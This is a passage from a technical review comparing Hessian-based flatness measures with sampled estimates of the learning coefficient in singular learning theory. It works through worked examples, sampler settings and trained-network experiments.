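In *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2026) build the preference for a low trace into a sampler. At each step, their method computes the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy of the parameters, which amounts to adding $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(H)$ to the loss being sampled. They describe ordinary SGLD as largely insensitive to the geometry of the loss. That is true of the probability density at a single point, which depends only on the loss there, but the probability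 of a region also depends on its volume. Between two equally good minima, ordinary SGLD is therefore more likely to sample near the one with the lower λ once $t$ is large.

In their method, the trace soon outweighs this effect. They set σ² to about $t^{-0.55}$, so each unit of trace lowers the log-probability of a minimum by $\tfrac12t^{0.45}$, while each unit of λ lowers it by $\log t$. At $t = 10^6$, these are about 250 and 14. If two minima had equal loss and the trace varied little around each, lowering the trace of one by 1 would therefore raise its probability about as much as lowering its λ by 18.

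### The trace and errors on new data

Several experiments link a lower trace to better generalisation. Zhang, Li and Ju lowered the trace by averaging the gradients at two copies of the network perturbed in opposite directions. Test accuracy rose from 59.8% with plain SGD to 62.3% on pictures of aircraft, from 76.0% to 77.4% on indoor scenes and from 61.7% to 66.6% on retina scans. Adding noise in only one direction at a time has the same expected objective but improved accuracy by less than a percentage point on each dataset, so the trace penalty alone does not explain the gain. Zhang, Li and Ju attribute the difference to the lower variance of the two-sided method.

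In matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of two weight matrices, a low trace can plausibly lead to a low λ. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the lowest trace among all factorisations of a given product is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values. Penalising this sum tends to produce low-rank products, which have a low λ. In the experiments of *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, label noise reduced both the trace and the sum of singular values, and the solutions generalised better. But doubling the product doubles the lowest trace without changing λ, so a low trace goes with a low λ only to the extent that small singular values lead to low rank.

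Classification gives clearer counterexamples. Granziol trained logistic regression on handwritten digits with three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty increased, validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94% and then 94.08%, while the trace rose from about 104 to 120 and then 134. The Hessian of logistic regression has the same rank at all finite weights, so the trace rose because curvature was stronger, not because more directions were curved. Granziol also reports that a larger network trained with an adaptive optimiser and weight averaging generalised better than one trained with SGD, despite having 30 times higher curvature.

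Cross-entropy curvature falls as a classifier becomes more confident. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives an exact formula for the Hessian trace over a convolutional layer's weights. The formula contains the factor $\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)$, where $\hat y_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. With two classes, this factor is 0.18 when the network gives one class a probability of 0.9, and 0.002 at a probability of 0.999. Larger weights can therefore reduce the trace by making predictions more confident, without changing any decisions. Weight decay keeps the weights small and the predictions less confident, which raises the trace.

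Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026), in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, find a similar split in a two-layer network they can analyse mathematically. When they vary the amount of training data, the trace falls along with the test error in regression, but in classification it does so reliably only when the network has many more parameters than examples. With fewer parameters than examples, the relation can reverse. They compare solutions across data sets of different sizes, so these results do not show whether the trace could rank networks trained on the same data.

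Sharpness does not reliably correlate with generalisation, even when it is measured in a way that does not change under rescaling. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested such measures. They correlated well with generalisation in restricted settings, such as one family of image classifiers trained with a particular kind of data augmentation, but not across all models together. The correlation was much weaker for vision transformers.

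### Corrections for symmetry

One remedy for the rescaling problem is to use the lowest trace among all rescaled copies of a network. For the one-hidden-layer network above, minimizing over α gives $2\sqrt{T_1T_2}$, which doesn't depend on how the weights are divided between layers. For $(ab-1)^2$, this equals 4 at every minimum. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) proposes a rescaling-invariant version of the trace for networks without biases and computes it without building the whole Hessian.

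In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) go further and treat all rescaled or reordered copies of a network as a single point. They measure curvature relative to changes in the network's output rather than in its weights. In the $(ab-1)^2$ example, the output depends only on the product $p = ab$, and the loss $(p-1)^2$ has second derivative 2 at every point on the curve $ab = 1$.

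Their construction works only if rescaling accounts for every direction in which a small parameter change leaves the function unchanged to first order. This excludes networks with inactive hidden units or with pairs of units that compute the same feature. When a network fits perfectly under squared error, and every change in its function changes its outputs on the data, the corrected curvature is available where counting parameters and symmetries already gives λ, as in Graziani's polynomial networks. It is not available at the degenerate solutions where λ can fall below that count.

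Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, use Rényi entropy to measure how evenly the Hessian's eigenvalues are spread, regardless of their overall size. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results add up to 1 like probabilities, and compute the entropy of the results. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so it doesn't change the entropy of that layer's Hessian. They call a layer flatter when its entropy is higher, and report that the entropy tracks generalisation better than the trace does across several image classifiers. However, they chose the entropy's free parameter separately in each case to give the highest correlation, which favours their measure.

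A loss can be flatter in this sense and still have a higher λ. The exponential of the entropy is a soft count of curved directions, which equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Among the three losses with trace 2, the count is 1 for both $x^2$ and $x^2+y^4$, and 2 for the round bowl. Rényi sharpness therefore rates the round bowl as the flattest, although its λ is the highest of the three.

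### Fourth-order growth as a tie-breaker

None of these corrections can distinguish $x^2$ from $x^2+y^4$, because they use only second derivatives. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, proposes a definition of flatness that accounts for higher-order growth. Under this definition, one minimum is flatter than another if the largest change in the loss within a small distance of it is smaller.

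Josz's example is the loss $x_2^2 + x_1^2x_2^4$. Every point with $x_2 = 0$ is a minimum with eigenvalues 2 and 0, so the Hessian cannot distinguish them. The fourth-order term disappears only at $x_1 = 0$, which makes the origin the single flattest minimum under the new definition. Gradient descent with slowly decreasing steps also converges there. Gaussian noise gives the same ranking, since the expected loss rise is

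$$\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^4(x_1^2+\sigma^2),$$

and this is smallest at the origin.

Yet λ is 1/2 at all of these minima. The loss equals $x_2^2(1+x_1^2x_2^2)$, and the factor in brackets is nearly 1 close to any minimum, so the volume shrinks at the same rate everywhere along the line. The fourth-order term increases the loss only in a direction that is already curved, so it leaves no residual function, unlike the $y^4$ in $x^2+y^4$.

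## When curvature reproduces a sampled estimate

Researchers usually test Hessian-based measures against the sampled estimate $\hat\lambda$ instead of the exact λ. This estimate depends on the weight $t$ of the loss and the strength γ of the pull towards $w^*$. If the loss is quadratic throughout the region the sampler reaches, the Hessian determines $\hat\lambda$, even where $\hat\lambda$ is far from λ. The calculations below first assume a sampler that draws exactly from its target distribution. Real samplers add errors, which researchers have measured on models with a known λ.

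### The estimate on a quadratic loss

Suppose the excess loss is exactly $\tfrac12\sum_i h_iu_i^2$, with axes along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. The sampler then draws displacements $u$ with a density proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^d (t h_i+\gamma)\,u_i^2\Bigr).$$

Each $u_i$ is Gaussian with variance $1/(th_i+\gamma)$ and raises the average loss by $\tfrac12h_i/(th_i+\gamma)$. Adding up the directions and multiplying by $t$ gives

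$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{t h_i}{t h_i+\gamma}.$$

A direction contributes ¼ when its curvature equals γ/t. If the curvature is well above γ/t, the loss confines the sampler and the contribution is nearly ½. If it is well below, the pull confines the sampler before the loss has risen much, and the contribution is nearly zero.

Dividing the numerator and denominator of each term by $t$ turns the sum into $\sum_i h_i/(h_i+\gamma/t)$, the *effective dimension* with threshold $\gamma/t$. The estimate is half of it. David MacKay introduced the effective dimension in the early 1990s as the number of parameters that the data determine more strongly than the prior does, and Wesley Maddox, Gregory Benton and Andrew Gordon Wilson revived it for deep networks in 2020. Muta and Imaizumi point out that it never exceeds the Hessian rank. MacKay's threshold is the prior precision divided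 by $n$. With the usual $t = n/\log n$ and $\gamma$ equal to the prior precision, the sampler's threshold is $\log n$ times MacKay's.

The formula has two limits. When every non-zero $th_i$ far exceeds γ, $\hat\lambda$ approaches $r/2$, which is also the true λ because a quadratic loss leaves no residual function. When every $th_i$ is far below γ, the denominators are all close to γ and

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{t}{2\gamma}\operatorname{Tr}(H).$$

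Here the sampler amounts to adding noise of variance $1/\gamma$ to every parameter, and the trace gives the resulting rise in loss. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) derives this strong-pull limit and a more general version of the formula, writing the pull as a radius of $1/\sqrt\gamma$.

The estimate is also the slope of the damped Laplace penalty. If we replace $n$ by $t$ and α by γ in $\tfrac12\sum\log(1+nh_i/\alpha)$ and differentiate with respect to $\log t$, we get the formula for $\hat\lambda$. More generally, for any loss, $\hat\lambda$ is the slope of the free energy against $\log t$ at the $t$ the researcher chose, because the average excess loss is the derivative of the free energy with respect to $t$. λ is the limit of this slope as $t$ goes to infinity.

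### A spectrum with three groups

With a million training examples, $t$ is about 72,400, so setting γ = 100 gives a threshold γ/t of about 0.0014. Suppose the Hessian has 10 eigenvalues equal to 1, another 1,000 equal to $10^{-3}$, and 100,000 equal to $10^{-6}$.

| Curvature | Directions | $th/(th+\gamma)$ | Contribution to $\hat\lambda$ | Share of trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 10 | 0.999 | 5.0 | 90% |
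| $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 0.42 | 209.9 | 9% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 100,000 | 0.0007 | 36.2 | 1% |

The estimate is about 251, and most of it comes from the eigenvalues of $10^{-3}$. Half the rank is 50,505, about two hundred times the estimate. The strong-pull formula gives 4,017 because it assigns 3,619 to the ten steepest directions, which together can contribute at most 5.

If the loss is quadratic, λ is 50,505 and the sampler's estimate is far from it, even though the soft count predicts that estimate correctly. At γ = 100, an eigenvalue of $10^{-6}$ would contribute ¼ to the soft count only once $t$ reached $10^8$, which would require about two billion examples.

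Changing γ changes both the estimate and the part of the spectrum it comes from:

| γ | From $h=1$ | From $h=10^{-3}$ | From $h=10^{-6}$ | $\hat\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 500 | 49,319 | 49,824 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 493 | 3,375 | 3,873 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 210 | 36 | 251 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 8.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.38 |

Only the first row is close to half the rank, and only the last is close to the strong-pull formula, which gives 0.40 there. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, write the pull as $\gamma\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$, without the usual ½. Setting γ = 100 in their formula is therefore equivalent to γ = 200 in the notation here, and the estimate would be 156 instead of 251.

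Published settings differ by much more than that. With γ = 1, the threshold is about 0.007 in Muta and Imaizumi's experiments, which use 1,024 inputs, and about 0.0002 in Lau and colleagues' experiments, which use 50,000 training examples. It is 0.000014 in the sampler benchmark described below, which uses a million examples. Estimates made with different thresholds can disagree because they count different parts of the same spectrum.

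A soft count is a fair test only if its threshold comes from the sampler's settings. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the count falls strictly from the Hessian rank to zero as the threshold rises. Every estimate between 0 and $r/2$ therefore has a matching threshold, so agreement at a threshold tuned after seeing the estimate is not evidence that curvature explains it.

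The formula also limits Muta and Imaizumi's proposal to use an estimate of λ as a cap on the number of non-zero eigenvalues. The rank bounds in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* and in their own theorem hold for λ but not for $\hat\lambda$. In the three-group example, $2\hat\lambda$ is 502 and the rank is 101,010. On a quadratic loss, the estimate does cap the number of eigenvalues above γ/t at $4\hat\lambda$, because each contributes at least ¼ to $\hat\lambda$. This is consistent with the rough agreement Muta and Imaizumi found in GELU networks.

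At finite γ, the estimate also loses λ's invariance under smooth changes of coordinates. If we measure the 1,000 parameters of curvature $10^{-3}$ in units ten times larger, their curvature becomes 0.1 and their contribution rises from 210 to 493. Furman and Lau tested a related change by rescaling two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same within statistical error, provided they adjusted each layer's step size by hand. Under the formula, the estimate can stay the same when rescaling leaves every non-zero curvature well above the threshold, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

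*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) proposes a second estimator, $t^2$ times the variance of the sampled loss, which converges to the same λ and needs no baseline loss. On a quadratic loss, each direction contributes $\tfrac12\bigl(th/(th+\gamma)\bigr)^2$, so its usual count, $th/(th+\gamma)$, is squared. For the three-group spectrum, this estimator gives 93 and the mean-based estimator gives 251. The two agree only if nearly every direction counts fully or not at all, so a large gap between them is a sign that $\hat\lambda$ depends heavily on γ.

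### Fourth-order growth

So far the loss has been exactly quadratic. Now take a single direction with loss $\tfrac12hw^2+w^4$ and switch off the pull. Substituting $w = t^{-1/4}x$ turns $t$ times the loss into $\tfrac12h\sqrt t\,x^2+x^4$, so the estimate depends on $h$ and $t$ only through the product $h\sqrt t$. Integrating by parts gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac14+\frac14\,h\sqrt t\;\mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

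This is 0.48 when $h\sqrt t$ is 10, 0.32 when it is 1 and 0.26 when it is 0.1. The quartic term dominates once $h$ falls below roughly $t^{-1/2}$, which is 0.0037 at $t$ ≈ 72,400. The sampler then returns about ¼, although λ is still ½.

When the pull is weak, the quadratic formula misses almost all of such a direction's contribution, because it gives nearly zero if $th$ is far below γ. But the pull only starts to confine the sampler in a quartic direction when γ approaches $\sqrt t$, here about 269. For a pure $w^4$ direction, the true contribution is 0.25 at γ = 1, 0.22 at γ = 100 and 0.002 at γ = 10,000, while the quadratic formula gives zero at all three values.

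These contributions add up when many directions are nearly flat. Suppose the loss in each of the 100,000 flattest directions of the three-group example also contains a term $w^4$. At γ = 100, these directions then contribute about 22,100 instead of 36, and the estimate rises from 251 to about 22,300, although the Hessian is unchanged. Quartic terms with a coefficient of 0.001 would still add about 1,800. With a coefficient of $10^{-6}$, they would add only about 2, and the soft count would be accurate again.

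More generally, a small term $cw^4$ changes a direction's contribution by at most about

$$\frac{3\,c\,t}{(th+\gamma)^2}.$$

It raises the contribution of directions that the soft count puts below ¼ and lowers that of the others. A stronger pull keeps the sampler away from the higher-order growth that makes λ differ from half the rank. This shrinks the error and makes the sampled estimate easier to predict from curvature.

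### Conditions for agreement

These calculations suggest that a soft count should match a sampled estimate under the following conditions:

- The count uses the sampler's own $t$ and γ, and the Hessian of the loss being sampled.
- The total correction from higher-order terms, within the distance the sampler travels, is small compared with the count.
- The network is close to a minimum, with little slope and no strongly negative curvature.
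- The sampler has reached equilibrium in every direction that matters, with a step small enough for the steepest one.

Networks often fail the third condition, because training usually stops before the gradient vanishes. In Cai's formula, a gradient $g$ in flat directions lowers the estimate by $t^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$. With the settings of the three-group example, a gradient of length 0.001 lowers it by 52. In Cai's experiments on five small networks that classify handwritten digits, the estimate averaged −3,161 after one epoch of training and 373 after 100. A soft count over non-negative eigenvalues cannot reproduce the first average, because it is never negative.

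Negative curvature causes a similar problem. An eigenvalue of −0.001 contributes −1.3 at these settings, which outweighs two fully counted positive directions. For eigenvalues below −γ/t, the quadratic approximation breaks down because the pull toward $w^*$ is too weak to hold the sampler nearby.

### Step size, chain length and pull

Let η be the sampler's step size, which is also the variance of the noise it adds to each parameter at every step. On a quadratic loss, taking finite steps multiplies a direction's contribution by

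$$\frac{1}{1-\eta\,(th+\gamma)/4},$$

and the chain diverges if $\eta(th+\gamma)$ exceeds 4. Cai checked this bias on the loss $u^2$, where λ = ½. At a moderate step size the theory gives 0.526, and five runs averaged 0.5275. Doubling the step size moved the theoretical value to 0.556 and the measured one to 0.555.

Smaller steps reduce this bias but make the chain slower. After $k$ steps, a chain that starts at $w^*$ has reached a fraction of about $1-e^{-\eta(th+\gamma)k}$ of its final variance in a direction of curvature $h$. In the three-group example, keeping the bias in the steepest directions to 5% requires η ≈ 0.0000028. With that step size, the expected reading after 2,000 steps is about 149 instead of 251, mainly because the chain has not fully spread out along the directions of curvature $10^{-3}$. After 10,000 steps it is about 247. A short chain therefore lowers the reading much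 as a stronger pull would, and a researcher could mistake the shortfall for a failure of the soft count.

Muta and Imaizumi's chains may not have fully equilibrated. They ran 2,500 steps of size 0.0003 with γ = 1 and discarded the first 750. If their step size is defined the same way as η, a direction with curvature exactly at the threshold contributed on average only about 61% of what it would at equilibrium.

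The baseline loss must also be accurate, because the estimator multiplies any error in it by $t$. At $t$ ≈ 72,400, an error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by 72. Cai tried using the lowest noisy loss seen along the chain as the baseline for $u^2$, and got 11.0 when the correct estimate was about 0.53.

A singular loss is harder to calibrate. For $u^2v^2$, λ is ½ and the multiplicity is 2. Cai shows that an ideal sampler centred at the origin returns approximately

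$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac12-\frac{1}{\log(16\,t/\gamma^2)-0.577},$$

which is 0.43 at $t$ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25. Raising $t$ to a million only brings it to 0.45. The Hessian at the origin is zero, so the soft count there is zero at every setting.

Cai's simulations of this loss used a chain centred at (0.2, 0.2), slightly off the minima, where the ideal value is also 0.43. The average estimate was 0.30 at a small step size, 0.40 at fifty times that size and 0.57 at a thousand times. The estimate closest to the known λ of ½ was 0.52, at a step size that Cai classes as severely unstable, so an estimate close to λ doesn't show that the step size is sound. The estimate also depended on the strength of the pull, γ. At the middle step size, it was 1.73 at γ = 400, 0.33 at γ = 25 and between 0.39 and 0.40 for γ of 1 or less.

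In the digit classifiers, Cai used a version of Imai's variance estimator that subtracts the noise caused by evaluating the loss on small batches. Halfway through training, this noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. At the end of training, the corrected estimate rose from 70 to 894 as the radius of the pull grew eightfold, which lowers γ by a factor of 64. On a quadratic loss, the estimate would have stayed constant if all the counted curvatures were far above the threshold, and risen about 4,000-fold if all were far below. The networks appear to lie between these limits, where neither the rank nor the trace alone predicts the estimate. Some of the change may come from the remaining slope or from step-size errors, which the experiment did not separate from the effect of the pull.

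### Checks against exact values

In small models, the estimators can come close to the exact λ. Imai simulated a mixture of two normal distributions with λ = 0.75, drawing 1,000 data sets for each sample size. The variance estimator averaged 0.835 with 50 observations and 0.764 with 1,000, but the spread between data sets stayed at about 0.14. In theory, the spread shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so increasing n from 1,000 to a million reduces it by less than a third.

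Deep linear networks allow the same check at scale, because Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and found that the SGLD estimates stayed close to the formula's values across the whole range. The agreement also held for solutions found by training. However, Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all perfect solutions, and the λ of the solution they sampled could be larger.

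On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD gave nearly the same estimates as a slower method that computes gradients on the full data set and corrects for its finite steps. This held for 100 to 100,000 examples, which suggests that using small batches introduced little error there. The agreement does not show that the estimates equal λ, because both methods are designed to sample from the same distribution at the same finite $t$.

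Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, closed the gap in the deep linear test by computing the exact λ at each solution they sampled. They compared five samplers at γ = 1 with a million data points and 50,000 steps per chain. In networks of about 10 million parameters, every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant share of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size to each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. This is expected from the quadratic calculation, in which a single step size has to suit both steep and flat directions. Urdshals and colleagues use the same type of sampler for transformers.

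Accuracy also depended on the solution. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones, where several families of solutions cross. Larger steps did not help much and caused more numerical failures. The preconditioned variant overestimated λ at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. The adaptive samplers ranked pairs of networks by λ correctly even at step sizes too small for accurate values.

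No theorem guarantees these results. The known convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient exceeds this limit when $N \geq 2$.

Deep linear networks are also an easy case in one respect, because their λ always equals half the local codimension (the dimension of the parameter space minus that of the set of perfect solutions). In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the loss $w^4$ has codimension 1 but λ = ¼, so the benchmark contains nothing like it. Good results on the benchmark are therefore weak evidence about networks with many quartic directions, where soft counts and sampling should differ most.

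*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives exact values for more degenerate cases, using an algorithm that handles any polynomial loss in two parameters. The algorithm plots the exponents of each term as a point, draws the boundary of the region above and to the right of these points, and finds where the diagonal crosses that boundary. For $x^2+y^4$, the boundary runs from (2, 0) to (0, 4) and the diagonal meets it at (4/3, 4/3), so λ = 1/(4/3) = 3/4. This method can give the wrong λ if the coordinates are poorly chosen. The loss $(a+b^2)^2$ has the same boundary but λ = ½, so the algorithm first looks for a change of variables that straightens the curved valley.

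They applied it to networks with two parameters, repeated in every layer, whose activation function squares its input. With the same settings throughout, SGLD's estimates were too low in every case, by 9.7% at depth 1 and 75.2% at depth 5. The pull may be part of the reason, since deeper networks of this kind have losses of higher degree. In a direction where the loss grows like $w^{2k}$, the pull starts to confine the sampler when γ approaches $t^{1/k}$. At $t$ ≈ 72,400, $t^{1/k}$ is 269 for $w^4$ but only about 4 for $w^{16}$, so a γ that works for a shallow network can be far too large for a deep one.

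## Curvature and the learning coefficient compared in trained networks

Researchers have compared Hessian curvature, usually measured by the trace, with the sampled estimate $\hat\lambda$ at single solutions and along whole training runs. In these experiments, the trace and $\hat\lambda$ can rank two networks' complexity in the same order but show complexity changing at different times during training.

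### Modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. Networks often learn several circuits for this task, each able to produce the answer alone. This redundancy is hard to account for by counting Hessian eigenvalues.

To see why, suppose a network has $c$ circuits and one correct circuit is enough for zero loss. Each circuit has $D$ parameters, and $v_j$ is their displacement from the correct values in circuit $j$. A simple loss with this property is

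$$\lVert v_1\rVert^2\,\lVert v_2\rVert^2\cdots\lVert v_c\rVert^2.$$

If two or more circuits are correct, all second derivatives vanish and the Hessian has rank 0. When all $c$ circuits are correct, λ is $D/2$, with multiplicity $c$, because every factor gives the same exponent. Counting the curved directions of each circuit separately and halving the total gives $cD/2$. For five circuits of 100 parameters each, λ is 50, while the rank gives 0 and the separate count gives 250.

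Sampled estimates of the learning coefficient differed by only about 10% across small trained networks with four to seven circuits. They grew in proportion to $p$, as theory predicts, but were about twice the theoretical value for a single circuit. These results are only indirect evidence for preferring sampling to eigenvalue counts, because the figures for the counts come from an idealised loss, not measured spectra.

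Other forms of redundancy do raise the estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* trains networks with one hidden layer, no biases and a squaring activation on the same task. The final $\hat\lambda$ grew linearly with $p$ and with the number of hidden units $K$, even though networks of every width learned to generalise. The paper derives a matching formula,

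$$\lambda = \tfrac12K(3p-1).$$

Each hidden unit has $2p$ input weights and $p$ output weights. Rescaling one set against the other leaves the function unchanged, so each unit contributes $3p-1$ directions that do change it. The formula assumes a generic solution, where the minima form a smooth manifold and the loss grows quadratically away from it, so half the Hessian rank would equal λ.

The experiments support the proportionality but not the size of λ. For $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, the formula gives λ = 80,896. There are 2,809 possible input pairs with 53 outputs each, so the loss depends on 148,877 output values, and the Hessian rank $r$ at a perfect fit cannot exceed this number. Since the network has $d = 162{,}816$ parameters, the general upper bound $(d+r)/4$ implies that λ is at most about 77,900. The formula gives too large a value because it treats all quadratic functions of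 the inputs as distinguishable, but modular addition has too few possible inputs to distinguish them all. The paper interprets its estimates only up to an unknown scale.

### Small networks with weights set by hand

Muta and Imaizumi compared the full Hessian spectrum with $\hat\lambda$ in small GELU and ReLU networks with three inputs, one output and a target of zero. They chose weights that made the output zero instead of training the networks, and did this in five ways for each network. In the first version, every unit in the last hidden layer had zero output weight. In each later version, one more of these units had zero input weights and a random output weight instead. All remaining weights were random.

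The estimates roughly satisfied the rank bound for GELU but not clearly for ReLU. Even the GELU result depended on counting only the large eigenvalues, because the spectrum decayed gradually, with no clear cutoff.

We can calculate the expected result for the smallest GELU network, which has five hidden units. Near zero, GELU is approximately $z/2 + 0.4z^2$. If a unit's input weights are zero, a small change in them therefore changes its output, to first order, by a linear function of the three inputs.

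| Units with zero input weights | Hessian rank $r$ | $r/2$ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 | 3.75 |

With no such units, the loss is quadratic in the five output weights, and no other weights contribute to λ. With one unit, the four zero output weights and the unit's three input weights are curved directions. With two units, the linear parts of their responses can cancel, so their six input weights supply only three curved directions. In the other three directions, the squared parts generally do not cancel, so the loss grows at fourth order and each direction adds 1/4 to λ.

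Adding a second such unit lowers the rank from 7 to 6 but raises λ from 3.5 to 3.75, so comparing the two solutions by rank would put them in the wrong order even if the spectrum were measured perfectly.

ReLU adds a numerical problem at these solutions. A unit with zero input weights sits on the kink of the activation. If its input weights move to $a$ and its output weight is $b$, its mean squared output on normally distributed inputs is $b^2\lVert a\rVert^2/2$, so the loss curves upwards. But common software defines the slope of ReLU at zero as zero, so automatic differentiation returns no curvature for these weights. A Hessian computed this way would have too low a rank, which would make the bound easier to satisfy. This error therefore does not explain the unclear ReLU results, but it makes them hard to interpret.

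### Stage boundaries in a regression transformer

Measuring curvature and $\hat\lambda$ throughout training can show whether they change at the same time. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues made this comparison in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), using a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each input sequence contains pairs $(x, y)$ generated by a new random linear rule plus noise, and the network must predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the pairs before it.

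Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and marked a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was zero, or close to zero and at a local minimum in size. This gave four boundaries and five stages. In the first stage, the network learned the best prediction that ignores the examples. In the second, it learned to use them, and in the third and fourth it specialised to the kind of data it saw in training. Runs from five random seeds produced similar stages.

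They computed the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues on a batch of 1,024 sequences. At the start of the second stage, the curvature measures and $\hat\lambda$ rose together. From about step 20,000, $\hat\lambda$ continued to rise while curvature fell. Both fell early in the third stage, but curvature began to rise around step 120,000. The curvature curves showed only one of the four boundaries.

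This test favours $\hat\lambda$, since the boundaries are defined by plateaus in $\hat\lambda$. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boundaries also depends on the smoothing and on how small a slope counts as zero. However, the first two boundaries are also clearly visible in the training loss curve, so the trace and the largest eigenvalues did not show at least one transition that does not depend on the sampler.

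Hoogland and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the dominance of the largest eigenvalues, which hides changes in the many flatter directions. The sampler settings they list correspond to $t$ and γ of about 67 each, so a direction with curvature 1 counts half as much toward $\hat\lambda$ as one with very large curvature. (They also give a rule that would make $t$ about 148, which would lower this half-weight threshold to about 0.45.) If all the curvatures were far below 1 and the loss were quadratic, $\hat\lambda$ would be about half the trace, and the two curves would have the same shape. Their shapes differed, so either some directions had curvatures near or above the threshold, or slope and higher-order terms affected the estimate.

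### Natural gradient descent against SGD

Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, compared networks trained with natural gradient descent (NGD) and with SGD. NGD multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which makes the steps larger in directions where the parameters barely affect the predictions. Saghir and colleagues expected these larger steps to carry the network away from highly degenerate regions, and so to produce a higher local learning coefficient λ than SGD. Because the Fisher matrix is nearly singular, they added a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting it. The larger this multiple, the more NGD resembles SGD.

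Fully connected and convolutional networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing had a higher $\hat\lambda$ after NGD than after SGD, across a range of widths and with one or two hidden layers. The trace, tracked alongside $\hat\lambda$ during training, was also higher for NGD. Reducing the smoothing of the Fisher matrix, which makes NGD less like SGD, raised $\hat\lambda$ further.

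In a further experiment, they trained a network with SGD until $\hat\lambda$ stabilised, then continued from that point with each method. $\hat\lambda$ often rose after the switch to NGD, while under SGD it stayed steady or rose more slowly. Raising SGD's learning rate a hundredfold did not increase $\hat\lambda$, which suggests that larger steps alone do not explain the effect. The experiment supports their explanation of the ranking but does not test the trace, because they report only $\hat\lambda$, the loss and the size of the updates.

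The two measures gave the same ranking, but under both training methods $\hat\lambda$ levelled off while the trace kept falling. A researcher who used the trace to decide when the network had stopped changing would have chosen a later point than one who used $\hat\lambda$.

To choose between two training methods, a substitute for λ only has to put their solutions in the right order. To find when a network's internal structure changes, it has to rise, fall and level off at the same checkpoints as λ. Agreement on a ranking is also easier to reach by chance, since an unrelated measure would give two methods the same order as λ half the time. Part of the gap in $\hat\lambda$ could arise if the SGD networks were further from a minimum, because a remaining slope in the loss lowers the estimate.

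A continued fall in the trace is expected as a classifier grows more confident, because confidence lowers the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. If 100 directions have curvatures 100 times the sampler's threshold and those curvatures all halve, the trace also halves, but on a quadratic loss $\hat\lambda$ falls only from 49.5 to 49.0.

### Grokking

Grokking, or delayed generalisation, occurs when a network fits its training data early but performs badly on new data for a long time before improving abruptly. The grokking experiment in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* trains the squaring network, with $p = 53$ and 1,024 hidden units, on 40% of the possible additions. The published curves are averages over 100 random seeds.

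The paper measures the trace with Hutchinson's estimator, which avoids computing the whole Hessian. It draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, and computes $Hv$ by automatic differentiation. The average of $v^\top Hv$ over many such vectors approaches the trace. Each measurement here used 100 vectors. If they are Gaussian, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(h_1^2+\dots+h_d^2)}{100}}.$$

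The measurement noise is about 14% of the trace if one eigenvalue dominates, and much less if many contribute equally. Averaging over 100 seeds reduces it further, so it is unlikely to explain the shape of the trace curve.

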